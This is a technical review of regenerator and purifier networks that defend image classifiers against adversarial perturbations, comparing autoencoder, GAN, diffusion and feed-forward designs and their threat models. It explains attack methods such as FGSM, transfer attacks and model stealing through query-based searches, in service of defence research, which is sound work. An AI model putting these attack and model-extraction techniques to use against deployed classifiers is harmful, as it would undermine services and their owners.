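# Regenerator networks as a defence against adversarial images, and how training on a surrogate model affects their transfer

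## What a regenerator does and which models are involved

A regenerator is a neural network that defends an image classifier by building a new version of each incoming image and passing that version to the classifier in place of the original. An attacker can deliberately compute changes to an image that are too slight for a person to notice but make an accurate classifier give a wrong label. A good regenerator rebuilds the image so that these changes lose their effect and the picture stays recognisable. Research groups have also called such networks denoisers, reformers and purifiers, and they train them in quite different ways. Their shared advantage is that the classifier does not have to be retrained, and sometimes the defender does not even need access to its internals.

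### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Write x for an image, y for its correct label and F for the classifier. An adversarial example is a copy of the image to which someone has added a small perturbation δ on purpose:

x′ = x + δ, where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The attacker wants F(x′) to differ from y. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value at once by up to 8 steps in either direction. Some attacks keep the total size of the perturbation small instead, and the two kinds of limit are not interchangeable.

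*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) calls an image adversarial even if the attack fails, which makes it possible to measure accuracy on such images. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share for perturbed images, and it means little unless the attack and its budget are also given.

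Most attacks work by running the machinery of training backwards. Training computes how the loss, a number for how wrong the output is, changes with each weight of the network, and adjusts the weights to lower it. A gradient attack leaves the weights alone, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Four attacks come up again and again:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(F(x), y)), where J is the loss, so that nearly every pixel value moves by the full budget.
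- BIM, the basic iterative method (also I-FGSM), takes many smaller steps of the same kind and clips the result back inside the budget after each.
- Projected gradient descent, in this literature, is BIM from a random starting point within the budget.
- AutoAttack, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, combines several different attacks that leave the tester no parameters to tune.

### Why a perturbation made for one classifier fools another

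Gradient attacks need a classifier's weights, and an outsider rarely has those of the target. The outsider can often use another classifier instead, because a perturbation computed on one classifier tends to work on others that perform the same task. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) describes this as perhaps the most surprising property of adversarial examples, since it holds even for classifiers trained on different datasets. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it unchanged on another.

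Kurakin and colleagues found that this succeeds for anywhere from a few percent of adversarial examples to almost all of them. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) reports figures roughly in the middle of that range. Inception-v3, a standard photograph classifier, labelled 76.7% of the clean test images correctly. Perturbations computed on Inception-v3 itself, or on a group of networks that included it, cut this to 14.5% at a budget of 4/255. Perturbations of the same size computed on a related network, Inception-v4, cut it only to 61.2%. At 16/255, the Inception-v4 perturbations cut it to 41.0%, still far above the accuracy left by the direct attack.

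Researchers have not settled why transfer happens. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed early on that perturbations line up with a model's weight vector. According to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), that idea came from experiments on small images, and later work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, contradicted it. A geometric explanation has held up better. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites several studies in which different models learned intersecting decision boundaries. If two networks divide up the space of images in similar places, a step across one network's boundary has a good chance of crossing the other's too.

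Attacks do seem to transfer better between similar models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect faked images, links transfer to a shared network backbone, architecture family, pretraining and training data. It also finds that attacks from a single source model can badly understate how vulnerable a target is. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations also transfer better when the source model has undergone adversarial training (training on perturbed images), even between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which have very different designs.

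### Four roles that one network can share

A regenerator R processes each image before it reaches the classifier F, so the label comes from F(R(x)) instead of F(x). From outside, the two networks look like a single model, the defended pipeline. R has to make F(R(x′)) equal y on perturbed images without making F(R(x)) less accurate on clean ones. R(x′) only has to be an image that F labels correctly, so it doesn't need to match x pixel for pixel.

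An experiment with a regenerator involves other classifiers besides F, and papers often let one network do several jobs without remarking on it. The jobs are these:

| Role | What the model is for | Who picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Classifies the rebuilt image; the attacker wants it to err | Whoever runs the service |
| Guide model | Supplies the outputs or features in the regenerator's training loss | The defender |
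| Attack-source model | Provides the gradients behind the perturbed images used in training or in a test | The defender or tester |
| Attacker's surrogate | Stands in for the victim or the pipeline while the attacker computes perturbations | The attacker |

Some overlap between these roles is harmless. When a tester simulates an attacker's surrogate, that model is necessarily the attack-source model for the test images. A defender who cannot inspect the victim model needs a stand-in, the defender's surrogate, and normally uses it as the guide model. Other overlaps change how a result should be interpreted.

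In the main experiment of Liao and colleagues, Inception-v3 is the victim, the guide model, and an attack-source model. As the guide model, it provides the responses to the clean and rebuilt images that the training loss compares. As an attack-source model, it is used for the training images and one of the two test sets. The group then tested whether the finished regenerator could protect a different classifier, a ResNet, and concluded that it transfers. But they reused the old test images. On the set where the undefended Inception-v3 scored 14.5%, the undefended ResNet scored 63.3%. So the new victim differed from the guide model and also faced a much milder attack, because most of the perturbations came from other networks. (One attacking network was a ResNet-50 v2, a close relative of the new victim if not the same network.) Computing new perturbations on the ResNet would have separated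 the effect of changing the victim from the effect of weakening the attack.

The claim that a defence "transfers" is therefore meaningful only if we know which model was replaced, because a regenerator could still work after one replacement and fail after another. Replacing the victim while keeping the guide model tests whether the regenerator learned something general about images or only features specific to one classifier. Replacing the attack-source model while keeping the victim and guide model tests whether the regenerator works on unfamiliar perturbations.

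### What the attacker knows

Attackers differ in what they know about the victim and, independently, in what they know about the regenerator. An oblivious attacker has every weight of the victim but does not know that a regenerator exists. The attacker computes a perturbation to increase the loss of F(x), without accounting for the regenerator that the perturbed image will pass through.

The usual labels are unreliable here, because an attack computed on the undefended victim counts as white-box in one paper and black-box in another. Liao and colleagues call their attacks on the victim "white-box", the standard term for full knowledge, but admit in a footnote that "oblivious" would be correct. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) assume that the attacker always knows the classifier, and call an attack "blackbox" when the attacker does not know the defence's parameters.

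A transfer attacker also lacks the victim's weights, so they compute perturbations on a surrogate, a model trained for a similar task, and hope these fool the victim too. This attacker knows less about the victim than the oblivious one and is usually weaker, but needs no inside access.

An attacker who can send images to the defended pipeline and read its answers is in a stronger position. The attacker can use those answers to train a surrogate to imitate the pipeline, which is known as model stealing. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) simulate an attacker who starts with only 150 genuine images, adds synthetic ones, and gets the labels by querying. Kurakin and colleagues explain that this works so well because the queries need not be natural images, so the attacker can choose points that trace exactly where the target switches from one label to another. If the queries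 pass through the regenerator, the surrogate learns to imitate F(R(x)) rather than F(x), and the attack adjusts to the defence even if the attacker doesn't know it exists. An attacker can also use the answers to search for a perturbation directly, and NIST reports that recent methods of this kind typically need under 1,000 queries.

With full knowledge, the attacker has the weights of both networks, treats R as extra layers at the front of F, and increases the loss of F(R(x)) with the same gradient methods as before. This is the most direct form of adaptive attack, meaning any attack designed with knowledge of the defence. An attacker can also have partial knowledge. The "grey-box" attacker in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* has the classifier's weights and knows which defence is in place, but does not have the defence's weights. NIST advises testing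 defences against strong adaptive attacks because the field has a history of publishing defences that looked good against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones.

The defender may also know little about the victim model. Many companies offer a classifier only through a commercial interface, where a customer submits an image and gets back a label or a set of scores. *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2022) considers this situation, in which the company withholds the weights and often the training images as well, because they are proprietary or sensitive. *DAD* (Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty, 2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives biometric data as an example of images withheld for privacy, and adds that owners have little reason to share a dataset that is expensive to collect and curate. The defender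 can query such a service but cannot compute a gradient through it, and most ways of training a regenerator with a guide model need that gradient.

### From autoencoders to regenerators

The idea is nearly as old as research on adversarial images in deep networks. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a compact code and then reconstruct it, to turn perturbed handwritten digits back into the originals. They used four small classifiers, which misread practically every perturbed digit. With an autoencoder in front, the error rate fell to between 2.2% and 9.2%, whichever of the four had supplied the perturbed training images. They varied the attack-source model for training, always computed the test attack on the victim itself, and used no guide model. But when Gu and Rigazio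 attacked the autoencoder and classifier as a single network, they needed smaller perturbations than for the classifier alone. For their convolutional network, the average distortion dropped from 0.095 to 0.038. An ordinary denoising autoencoder, which learns from random noise and needs no adversarial images, also removed much of the effect and had the same weakness.

MagNet took up the second approach and trained only on clean images. It pairs detectors, which reject images that look unlike the training data, with an autoencoder that Meng and Chen call a reformer. Against attackers who ignored the defence, it kept accuracy on handwritten digits above 99% for nine attacks out of ten. Accuracy was zero against a full-knowledge version of the attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which uses optimisation to search for a small perturbation. Meng and Chen thought it very difficult to defend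 against an attacker with full knowledge, and proposed making the defence unpredictable by training several autoencoders and picking one at random for use, which raised accuracy to 80%. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites a finding that MagNet did less well against an attack that also ignored the defence but measured the size of its perturbations differently.

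Liao and colleagues applied the idea to full-size photographs in the same year and won the defence track of a Google Brain competition, ahead of more than a hundred other teams. Defense-GAN, from 2018, replaces the autoencoder with a generative model and searches that model's possible outputs for the one closest to the incoming image.

The word "regenerator" came later, in the paper on closed classifiers that Nayak and colleagues first posted in November 2022 and published at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024. They used it for a network that restores the fine detail that a preceding filter removes along with the perturbation.

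## Choosing the reconstruction network and its training loss

A defender must first decide how much the regenerator should learn from a classifier. It can learn what ordinary images look like without a classifier, or it can learn to produce images that a particular guide model classifies correctly. A regenerator that needs no classifier suits a closed victim model, but it tends to be slow because the generative methods repeat much of their computation for every image.

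### Searching a generator for the nearest image

Defense-GAN sits at the classifier-free end. Samangouei and colleagues first train a generative adversarial network (GAN) on clean images. Its generator G turns a short vector of random numbers, z, into an image, and its critic C gives each image a score for how real it looks. The two networks train against each other:

min over G, max over C: E[C(x)] − E[C(G(z))],

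where E stands for the average over real images x and random vectors z. The critic tries to widen the gap between the scores of real and generated images, and the generator tries to close it.

After training, the defender needs only the generator. For each incoming image x′, the defence searches for the vector whose generated image lies closest, and passes that image to the classifier:

z* = argmin over z of ‖G(z) − x′‖₂²  and  R(x′) = G(z*).

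A generator trained on clean digits should be able to produce a digit but not the adversarial pattern on top of it, so its reconstruction should omit the pattern. Because no formula gives z* directly, Defense-GAN runs gradient descent on z for a fixed number of steps from several random starting points and keeps the closest result.

Running the search for too many steps can lower accuracy on perturbed images, because the search eventually finds a vector that reproduces part of the perturbation too. In one test on handwritten digits, the attacker computed FGSM perturbations on a surrogate, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the 8/255 common for photographs. With ten starting points, accuracy on the perturbed digits rose from 79.6% at 25 steps to 93.3% at 400, then fell to 90.8% at 1,600, while accuracy on clean digits kept rising, from 92.7% to 99.6%. The best number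 of steps therefore depends on the attack, and Samangouei and colleagues concede that the settings may be hard to tune without knowing the attack. At 100 steps, increasing the number of starting points from one to twenty raised accuracy on perturbed digits from 53.3% to 94.6%.

Those figures come from a classifier trained on the generator's reconstructions. A defender with a closed victim model cannot retrain it, so they need reconstructions good enough for a classifier trained only on original images. The reconstructions of digits nearly meet this standard, but on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, clean accuracy at 200 steps was 91.5% with retraining and 83.7% without it.

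Training happens once, but the search runs for every image and takes time in proportion to the number of steps. With 50 steps and ten starts, one tiny greyscale image took 0.17 seconds on a single graphics card, which implies about 0.7 seconds for the 200 steps used in the main tests. Samangouei and colleagues also warn that GANs are difficult to train, and that a poorly trained one lowers accuracy on both clean and perturbed images.

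### Adding noise and taking it away again

Most current work on generative defences uses diffusion models instead. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise. During training, the program picks a clean image x and a noise level t, mixes in Gaussian noise n,

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n,

and asks the network n_θ to estimate the noise it has just added. The loss is

L_diffusion = ‖n − n_θ(xₜ, t)‖₂².

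The factor ᾱₜ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so almost nothing of the image remains at the highest noise level. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which turns this process into a defence, using a diffusion model that somebody has already trained. It starts from the attacked image x′ and goes only part of the way, adding noise up to a small level t* and then running the denoising steps back to zero. The added noise drowns the perturbation, and the denoising steps rebuild a natural-looking picture from what survives. The theoretical case rests on the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. As t grows, the divergence between the attacked images and the clean ones can only fall or stay level:

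∂ D_KL(attacked at level t ‖ clean at level t) / ∂t ≤ 0.

This result applies to whole populations of images and, as Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD*, does not guarantee that an individual image keeps its class. Enough noise can turn an image of one class into a convincing image of another, which they call purification error, while too little leaves the perturbation in place. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) describes the same trade-off and deals with it by repeating the cycle, so that later rounds can remove what earlier ones missed, and by steering the denoising towards the input. *LightPure* (2024) gives the amount of noise DiffPure needs as 7.5% to 15% of the full range of steps, depending on the dataset.

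More recent purifiers use more noise than that. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests such defences on images intended for vision-language models, reports that one of them, Divide-and-Conquer, sets the noise level at 40% of the range in the part of the image marked by an attention map and at 20% elsewhere. In those tests the attention map comes from the protected model's own activations. The diffusion model itself needs no classifier, but using it this way requires access to the protected model's internals.

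Nguyen and colleagues also add far more noise than DiffPure, and then keep the picture from drifting into another class by pulling it back towards the input during denoising. Pulling too hard would bring the perturbation back, a fault they find in the guided method from 2022. They therefore aim at a random point a short distance from the input:

target = x′ + u, where κ_min ≤ ‖u‖₂ ≤ κ_max.

Each denoising step mixes the diffusion model's update with a step towards this target. The weight on the target shrinks as the noise falls, and reaches zero before the end. On ImageNet they report 44.23% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, 2.07 points above the previous best. The attacker in that test knows the defence, so the figure is not comparable with the much higher accuracies that regenerators reach against oblivious attacks. I would not make much of the 2.07-point gain either, because when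 *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* reran two other diffusion purifiers on 256 ImageNet images, one scored 5 points below its published result and the other 2 points above.

*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) notes that the time per image grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps. Nguyen and colleagues timed several methods on ImageNet pictures with one H100 data-centre graphics processor. DiffPure took 4.13 seconds per image for 100 steps, a method that runs the diffusion model eight times took 47 seconds for 620 steps, and their own method took 1.08 seconds for 29 steps. They advertise a 47-fold speed-up over the slowest method, but their timings give a factor of about 43. Their method is just under four times as fast as DiffPure.

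A diffusion purifier can lower a classifier's accuracy on images unlike those the diffusion model was trained on, even if the classifier could handle them by itself. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, explain that people who train classifiers routinely recolour, rotate and blend the training images, whereas people who train diffusion models avoid this because they want natural-looking output. The diffusion model therefore pushes an unusual image towards the most similar images in its training data. When Chen and Lu recoloured ImageNet test images, accuracy fell about twice as far with diffusion purifiers as with their own feed-forward regenerator. DiffPure remains the standard diffusion defence for images, according to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), although attackers have since broken it by computing gradients through the whole denoising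 chain.

### Training on pairs of perturbed and clean images

A feed-forward regenerator does the expensive work in advance. The defender makes a perturbed copy x′ of each clean training image x and trains a network to turn x′ back into x. Afterwards each incoming image needs a single pass through the network. The simplest loss compares the two images pixel by pixel:

L_pixel = ‖R(x′) − x‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences. No classifier appears in this formula, but one still influences the result, because the defender needs an attack-source model to make the perturbed copies.

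Liao and colleagues compared this loss with three others that involve a guide model. Write H for the guide and H_l(x) for its response to x at layer l. The guide's weights stay fixed, and only the regenerator changes:

- Feature loss: ‖H₋₂(R(x′)) − H₋₂(x)‖₁, where H₋₂ is the output of the last convolutional layer.
- Logit loss: ‖H₋₁(R(x′)) − H₋₁(x)‖₁, where H₋₁ holds the logits, the raw class scores before the guide converts them into probabilities.
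- Class-label loss: J(H(R(x′)), y), the ordinary classification loss, which is the only one of the four that needs correct labels.

All three require more compute during training, because each update has to run images through the guide and backpropagate through it to the regenerator. They add no compute at test time, when the guide is no longer needed.

The network in most of these experiments was a U-Net. It shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again, while skip connections carry fine detail from the first half of the network to the second. It estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the input, rather than drawing the whole image from scratch. For comparison, the group also trained a plain autoencoder, which has no skip connections.

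The training set came from 30,000 ImageNet photographs, each attacked in seven ways using FGSM and its iterative version on three classifiers, separately or together. This gave 210,000 perturbed images with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. Training took 20 to 30 passes through these images on six graphics cards. This was little computation for the time, as the adversarially trained classifier used for comparison had needed about 200 passes through 1.2 million images.

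The results below are percentages of test images that Inception-v3, which was both guide and victim, labelled correctly.

| Regenerator and loss | Clean | Oblivious, 4/255 | Oblivious, 16/255 | Transfer from Inception-v4, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 41.0 |
| Autoencoder, pixel loss | 58.3 | 51.4 | 36.7 | 48.8 |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 55.7 |
| U-Net, feature loss | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 71.8 |
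| U-Net, logit loss | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| U-Net, class-label loss | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 71.1 |

The class-label loss did best against the oblivious attacks, but at 4/255 its accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones, which is suspicious. One known cause of such results is that an FGSM perturbation computed from the correct label can reveal that label. Liao and colleagues chose the logit loss as their default because it balanced clean and robust accuracy well.

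### Why removing pixel noise was not enough

At 16/255, the U-Net trained with the pixel loss reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 in the attacked images to 0.0164 in the rebuilt ones. But accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%, slightly worse than with no regenerator. The autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error (0.0360) but reached 36.7% accuracy.

When the same U-Net processed unperturbed images, it introduced a pixel error of 0.0150, and Inception-v3 still labelled 75.3% of them correctly. The rebuilt clean and adversarial images therefore had almost the same average pixel error, but accuracy on the two sets differed by more than 60 points. Accuracy depended on the pattern of the error, which an average over pixels does not measure.

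Liao and colleagues traced the problem through the classifier. For a modified image x_p, they measured how far each layer's response had moved from its response to the clean image:

E_l(x_p, x) = ‖H_l(x_p) − H_l(x)‖ / ‖H_l(x)‖.

A value of 0.1 means the response at layer l has changed by a tenth of its original size. They averaged this error over 30 attacked images and plotted it from the first layer to the last for four kinds of input: the attacked images, the outputs of the pixel-loss and logit-loss regenerators, and images with random noise. The pixel-loss outputs had little error at first, but it grew from layer to layer. By the top layer it was close to that of the attacked images and far above that of random noise. The logit-loss outputs ended near the level of random noise.

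They called this error amplification. An attacker chooses a perturbation because the classifier is unusually sensitive to it, and a weakened copy still points in the same sensitive direction. To see how much the regenerators removed, the group fitted a straight line between the true perturbation δ and the regenerator's estimate of it, d = x′ − R(x′):

d ≈ k · δ, which leaves (1 − k) · δ in the image.

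For the pixel loss, k was below 1, so part of the perturbation remained, and that part can easily be enough to fool a classifier. Inception-v3's accuracy dropped to 14.5% at 4/255, so even a regenerator that evenly removed three-quarters of a 16/255 perturbation, leaving 4/255, would produce an image about as damaging as before. *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision* (2021) also describes small input errors growing through a network, and adds that restoring the original is underdetermined because different clean images can share one perturbed version.

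It would be wrong to conclude that pixel losses never work. Chen and Lu report much better results with two newer regenerators that use them. One, DISCO, rebuilds images from features computed for each pixel. The other is their own MAEP, a masked autoencoder, meaning a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. During training, a random mask M hides half of the perturbed image in small patches, and the network has to produce the whole clean image:

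L_MAEP = ‖x − R(M ⊙ x′)‖₁,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so that hidden pixels become zero. At test time the network sees the full image.

Under an oblivious AutoAttack at 4/255 on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 73.9% with MAEP, 70.4% with DISCO and 0% undefended. Chen and Lu copied the DiffPure figure, 67.1%, from an earlier paper. Accuracy on clean images was about 78% with either feed-forward regenerator and 70% with DiffPure, against 80.9% undefended. The feed-forward regenerators also worked on datasets they had not been trained on. MAEP trained only on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, still gave 70.6% accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs.

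These figures are hard to reconcile with the 20.0% that Liao's pixel-loss U-Net scored at the same budget. The experiments used different networks, victim models and attacks, so they do not show which difference mattered. The network may explain the gap, since Liao's own autoencoder beat the U-Net under attack with the same loss. The attack may also explain it, since both regenerators in Chen and Lu's tests on small images did better against AutoAttack than against projected gradient descent. AutoAttack is reputed to be the stronger attack, so that result is odd unless its perturbations are easier to undo when the attacker has ignored the regenerator.

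### Helpful perturbations and the tie to a guide

The logit loss solved the amplification problem, even though the logit-guided outputs contained more pixel noise than the attacked images they started from. Its designers had expected cleaner images. In the straight-line fit, k was above 1, and the individual estimates scattered widely around the line. Liao and colleagues concluded that the regenerator removes some of the adversarial perturbation and adds a perturbation of its own that makes the image easier to classify correctly.

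The logit loss does not discourage this, because it is zero whenever the guide gives the rebuilt image the same scores as the clean one, however different the two look. Networks trained without logit guidance can also fall short of restoring the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes across an image, and found that they seldom reverse a perturbation and more often smooth or redirect it.

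The added perturbation is useful to a defender who owns the victim and uses it as the guide, but it may not be when the guide and the victim are different models. The regenerator may have learned changes that bring out features any good classifier would use, such as the outline of an animal. It may instead have learned to exploit quirks of the guide, in which case its additions could fail to help another classifier, or could harm it. The training loss is equally low in both cases, so only a test on other victims can distinguish them. Liao and colleagues' ResNet test was encouraging, but its attack was too mild to be conclusive. For their competition entry, they trained a separate feature-guided regenerator for each of four classifiers and averaged the resulting logits, so they did not rely on transfer between classifiers.

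The logit-guided regenerator worked well on classes it had not been trained on. The group trained it on 750 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested it on the other 250. Accuracy under the oblivious attack at 16/255 was 65.7%, compared with 15.3% undefended, so the regenerator had not simply memorised what each class looks like. But the guide model was the same in training and testing and covered all 1,000 classes, so this result is little evidence of how well the regenerator would protect a different victim model.

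### Training on distorted features, without labels

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, designed a regenerator, which they called a purifier, to defend victim models that were not used in its training. It still uses a guide model, but the guide is VGG, a public image network chosen without regard to the victim. Training does not use the guide's class decisions, either to make the perturbed images or to repair them.

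The perturbations come from an attack on the guide's internal features. Most attacks try to push an image across a decision boundary, which is partly specific to one classifier. This one looks for the image within the budget that changes the guide's features most:

maximise Δ(x, x′) = d(H_l(x), H_l(x′)), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

where d is a distance between two sets of features. The attack starts from a noisy copy of x, because an exact copy has a distance of zero and offers no difference to enlarge. From there it proceeds like the basic iterative method.

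The group had evidence that perturbations that distort features more also transfer better. When they ran the basic iterative attack for more steps, its perturbations distorted features less and fooled a second classifier less often. A variant with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, maintained its distortion and transferred better. Perturbations computed in the third block of VGG transferred best, perhaps because earlier layers capture only simple patterns and later ones are too specific to the classes. When used as an attack on its own, the method cut the accuracy of an Inception-ResNet from 100% to 14.1% at 16/255, while the basic iterative attack computed on the same VGG cut it to 85.6%.

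The regenerator trains on these images with a loss that has three parts:

L = α · L_adv + γ · L_img + λ · L_feat

- L_feat = Δ(x, R(x′)), the mean absolute difference between the guide's features for the clean and rebuilt images.
- L_img = ‖R(x′) − x‖₂, a pixel loss that encourages smoothness.
- L_adv = −log σ(C(R(x′)) − C(x)), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The critic C learns to tell clean images from rebuilt ones, and this term rewards the regenerator for fooling it, which restores fine texture.

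The weights were α = 0.005, γ = 0.01 and λ = 1. When the group removed the feature loss, training failed to reach a useful solution. Removing the pixel loss made only a small difference. They also left out the direct connection from input image to output that Liao's U-Net has, because it could let the perturbation back in.

Training used 25,000 photographs and four graphics cards. Every batch required several gradient steps through VGG to make the perturbations before the regenerator and the critic could update. At test time, the defence again takes one pass.

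Naseer and colleagues tested it with transfer attacks at budgets up to 16/255. The target classifier was an Inception-ResNet that had already undergone adversarial training, so the results are not due to the regenerator alone. The strongest attack used a group of classifiers and techniques that help perturbations survive shifts and resizing. It succeeded on 82.6% of images with Liao's regenerator, 74.5% with the best of the other earlier defences, and 31.9% with the new regenerator. Plain FGSM computed on Inception-v3 succeeded slightly less often with Liao's regenerator (2.1%) than with the new one (3.2%). The new regenerator's advantage was therefore mainly against kinds of attack that were not in Liao's training set.

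The training perturbations also mattered. The same network gave little protection against the strongest attack when the group trained it to remove Gaussian noise, and only somewhat more when they trained it on FGSM images.

The same regenerator worked for object detection as well as classification. Mask R-CNN, which locates objects in photographs, scored 59.9 on a standard measure of detection precision. An attack at 16/255 reduced this to 8.1, and the regenerator brought it back to 50.3. On clean images, the regenerator lowered the score by 5.5 points.

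The regenerator's own training uses no labels, but VGG learned its features from labelled images in ImageNet, the collection on which the tested classifiers were also trained. A victim model that handles X-rays or satellite pictures might depend on features that VGG never learned. The detection result is encouraging, but it still involves everyday photographs, which are similar to the images VGG was trained on.

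### Matching the choice to the victim

The defender's level of access to the victim rules out some of these options and makes others less attractive. Below, "open" means the defender can compute gradients through the victim, and "closed" means the defender can only query it.

| Choice | Open victim | Closed victim | Victim likely to be replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative projection (Defense-GAN, diffusion) | Makes little use of the access, though the defender can retrain the victim on rebuilt images | Needs only a generative model suited to the victim's images; slow for each image | No retraining while the kind of image stays the same |
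| Feed-forward network, pixel loss | Fast, and good in recent oblivious tests, but it failed badly with Liao's U-Net | Needs another classifier to make the training perturbations | The loss favours no classifier, though the training perturbations may |
| Feed-forward network, feature or logit loss | The victim can be its own guide, which gave the best results in Liao's comparison | Needs a surrogate as guide, and the regenerator may fit the surrogate too closely | May need retraining for each new victim |
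| Feed-forward network, label-free feature distortion | Useful if one regenerator has to serve several models | A public network can be the guide, if the victim's images resemble its training data | Designed for this case, and tested on classification, detection and segmentation |

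## Training a regenerator for a classifier that can only be queried

The guided losses need a gradient from the victim, which is unavailable when the victim can only be queried. Nayak and colleagues instead steal a copy of the victim, as an attacker would, and train the regenerator against the copy. Their defence, DBMA ("defending black box models against adversarial attacks"), also assumes that the defender has none of the victim's training images. Their earlier defence, DAD, addressed an easier case, in which the defender lacks the images but has the trained model.

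Write F for the victim, S for the defender's surrogate and R for the regenerator. The procedure has five steps:

1. Query F on synthetic images and train S to give the same answers.
2. Attack S to get a perturbed copy of each synthetic image.
3. Choose how much fine detail a wavelet filter should keep.
4. Train R on the filtered images, so that S responds to the rebuilt images as it did to the originals.
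5. Put the filter and R in front of F.

S is both the guide model and the attack-source model for the training images. F only answers queries, in the first and third steps, so R receives a training signal from F only through S.

### Stealing the victim in order to protect it

For the first step, DBMA uses a method that Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Ripper*, designed to show how exposed commercial classifiers are. It starts with a generator G, usually a GAN, trained on whatever images the defender can find. A random image from G will seldom look like any of the victim's classes, and the victim's uncertain answers to it would teach the surrogate little. The method therefore picks a class and searches for a vector z whose image the victim assigns to that class with high confidence:

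minimise over z: V(z) = Σᵢ (Fᵢ(G(z)) − tᵢ)²

Here Fᵢ is the victim's probability for class i, and tᵢ is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other class. Without the victim's gradient, the search has to work by trial and selection. It begins with 30 random vectors and keeps the ten with the lowest V. It then replaces the other twenty with copies of the best ten, adds random noise to the copies, and repeats. The search ends after ten rounds at most, or earlier if V falls below 0.02. The surrogate then trains on the resulting images with the victim's probabilities as its target:

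L_steal = −Σᵢ Fᵢ(x) · log Sᵢ(x), where x = G(z).

The search can need 230 queries for a single image, 30 at the start and 20 in each round, or nearly 15,000 for a batch of 64. Bărbălău and colleagues set out to maximise the copy's accuracy and put no limit on queries, but a defender who pays for each query may have to limit them. They suggest that a service could recognise the search by its pattern of requests and block it, or stop returning probabilities. Either measure would also stop a customer who wanted the copy for defence, unless the service made an exception.

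If the service returns only labels, V gives the search almost no guidance, because an image either has the chosen label or does not. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, use the gradients of the half-trained copy in place of the victim's. These gradients steer the generator towards more informative images, which improve the copy and therefore its gradients. Their method also forces the generator to produce the classes in equal numbers. Nayak and colleagues also tried this as the defender's stealing method, and DBMA worked about as well with it.

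### What "data-free" leaves out

"Data-free" means without the victim classifier's own training images. Black-Box Ripper still trains its generator on real images, called proxy data, and its results depend on how well those images suit the victim.

Bărbălău and colleagues measured this with a victim that classified CIFAR-10 at 82.5% accuracy. As proxies they used images from CIFAR-100, a companion set of similar small photographs, after removing the classes that the two sets share. With 90 proxy classes, the stolen copy reached 79.0% accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images. With six, it reached 69.9%. An earlier method, Knockoff Nets, trains the copy on the proxy images as they are, and it fell from 74.5% to 36.4% over the same range. The search for confident images thus makes up for much of what a poor proxy set lacks, though not for all of it. (The decline was not steady, since ten classes gave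 77.9% and forty gave 76.5%, but the group used a different type of generator for the smaller sets.)

The proxy images can be even less like the victim's own data. One victim classified ten species of monkey with 77.4% accuracy. A generator trained on photographs of celebrities' faces produced a copy with 69.4% accuracy, and one trained on cats and dogs produced a copy with 71.6%. Some of the images used for the second copy hardly resemble monkeys. In one, the search had surrounded a cat with leaves and branches, and the victim classified it as a common squirrel monkey with 99.37% confidence. In another, the search had turned a dog's snout into a red patch, and the victim classified it as a bald uakari, a monkey with a red face, with 99.98% confidence.

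Such an image can still help the surrogate learn which textures lead the victim to output "uakari". However, DBMA also uses the same synthetic images to train the regenerator. The regenerator has to restore the fine detail of real photographs, but it would be trained on images of dogs with red patches. A surrogate can therefore score well while the regenerator trained beside it does poorly on real images. The search also favours images that the victim classifies easily, whereas the images people send to a working service include blurred and ambiguous ones, on which a small reconstruction error is more likely to change the label.

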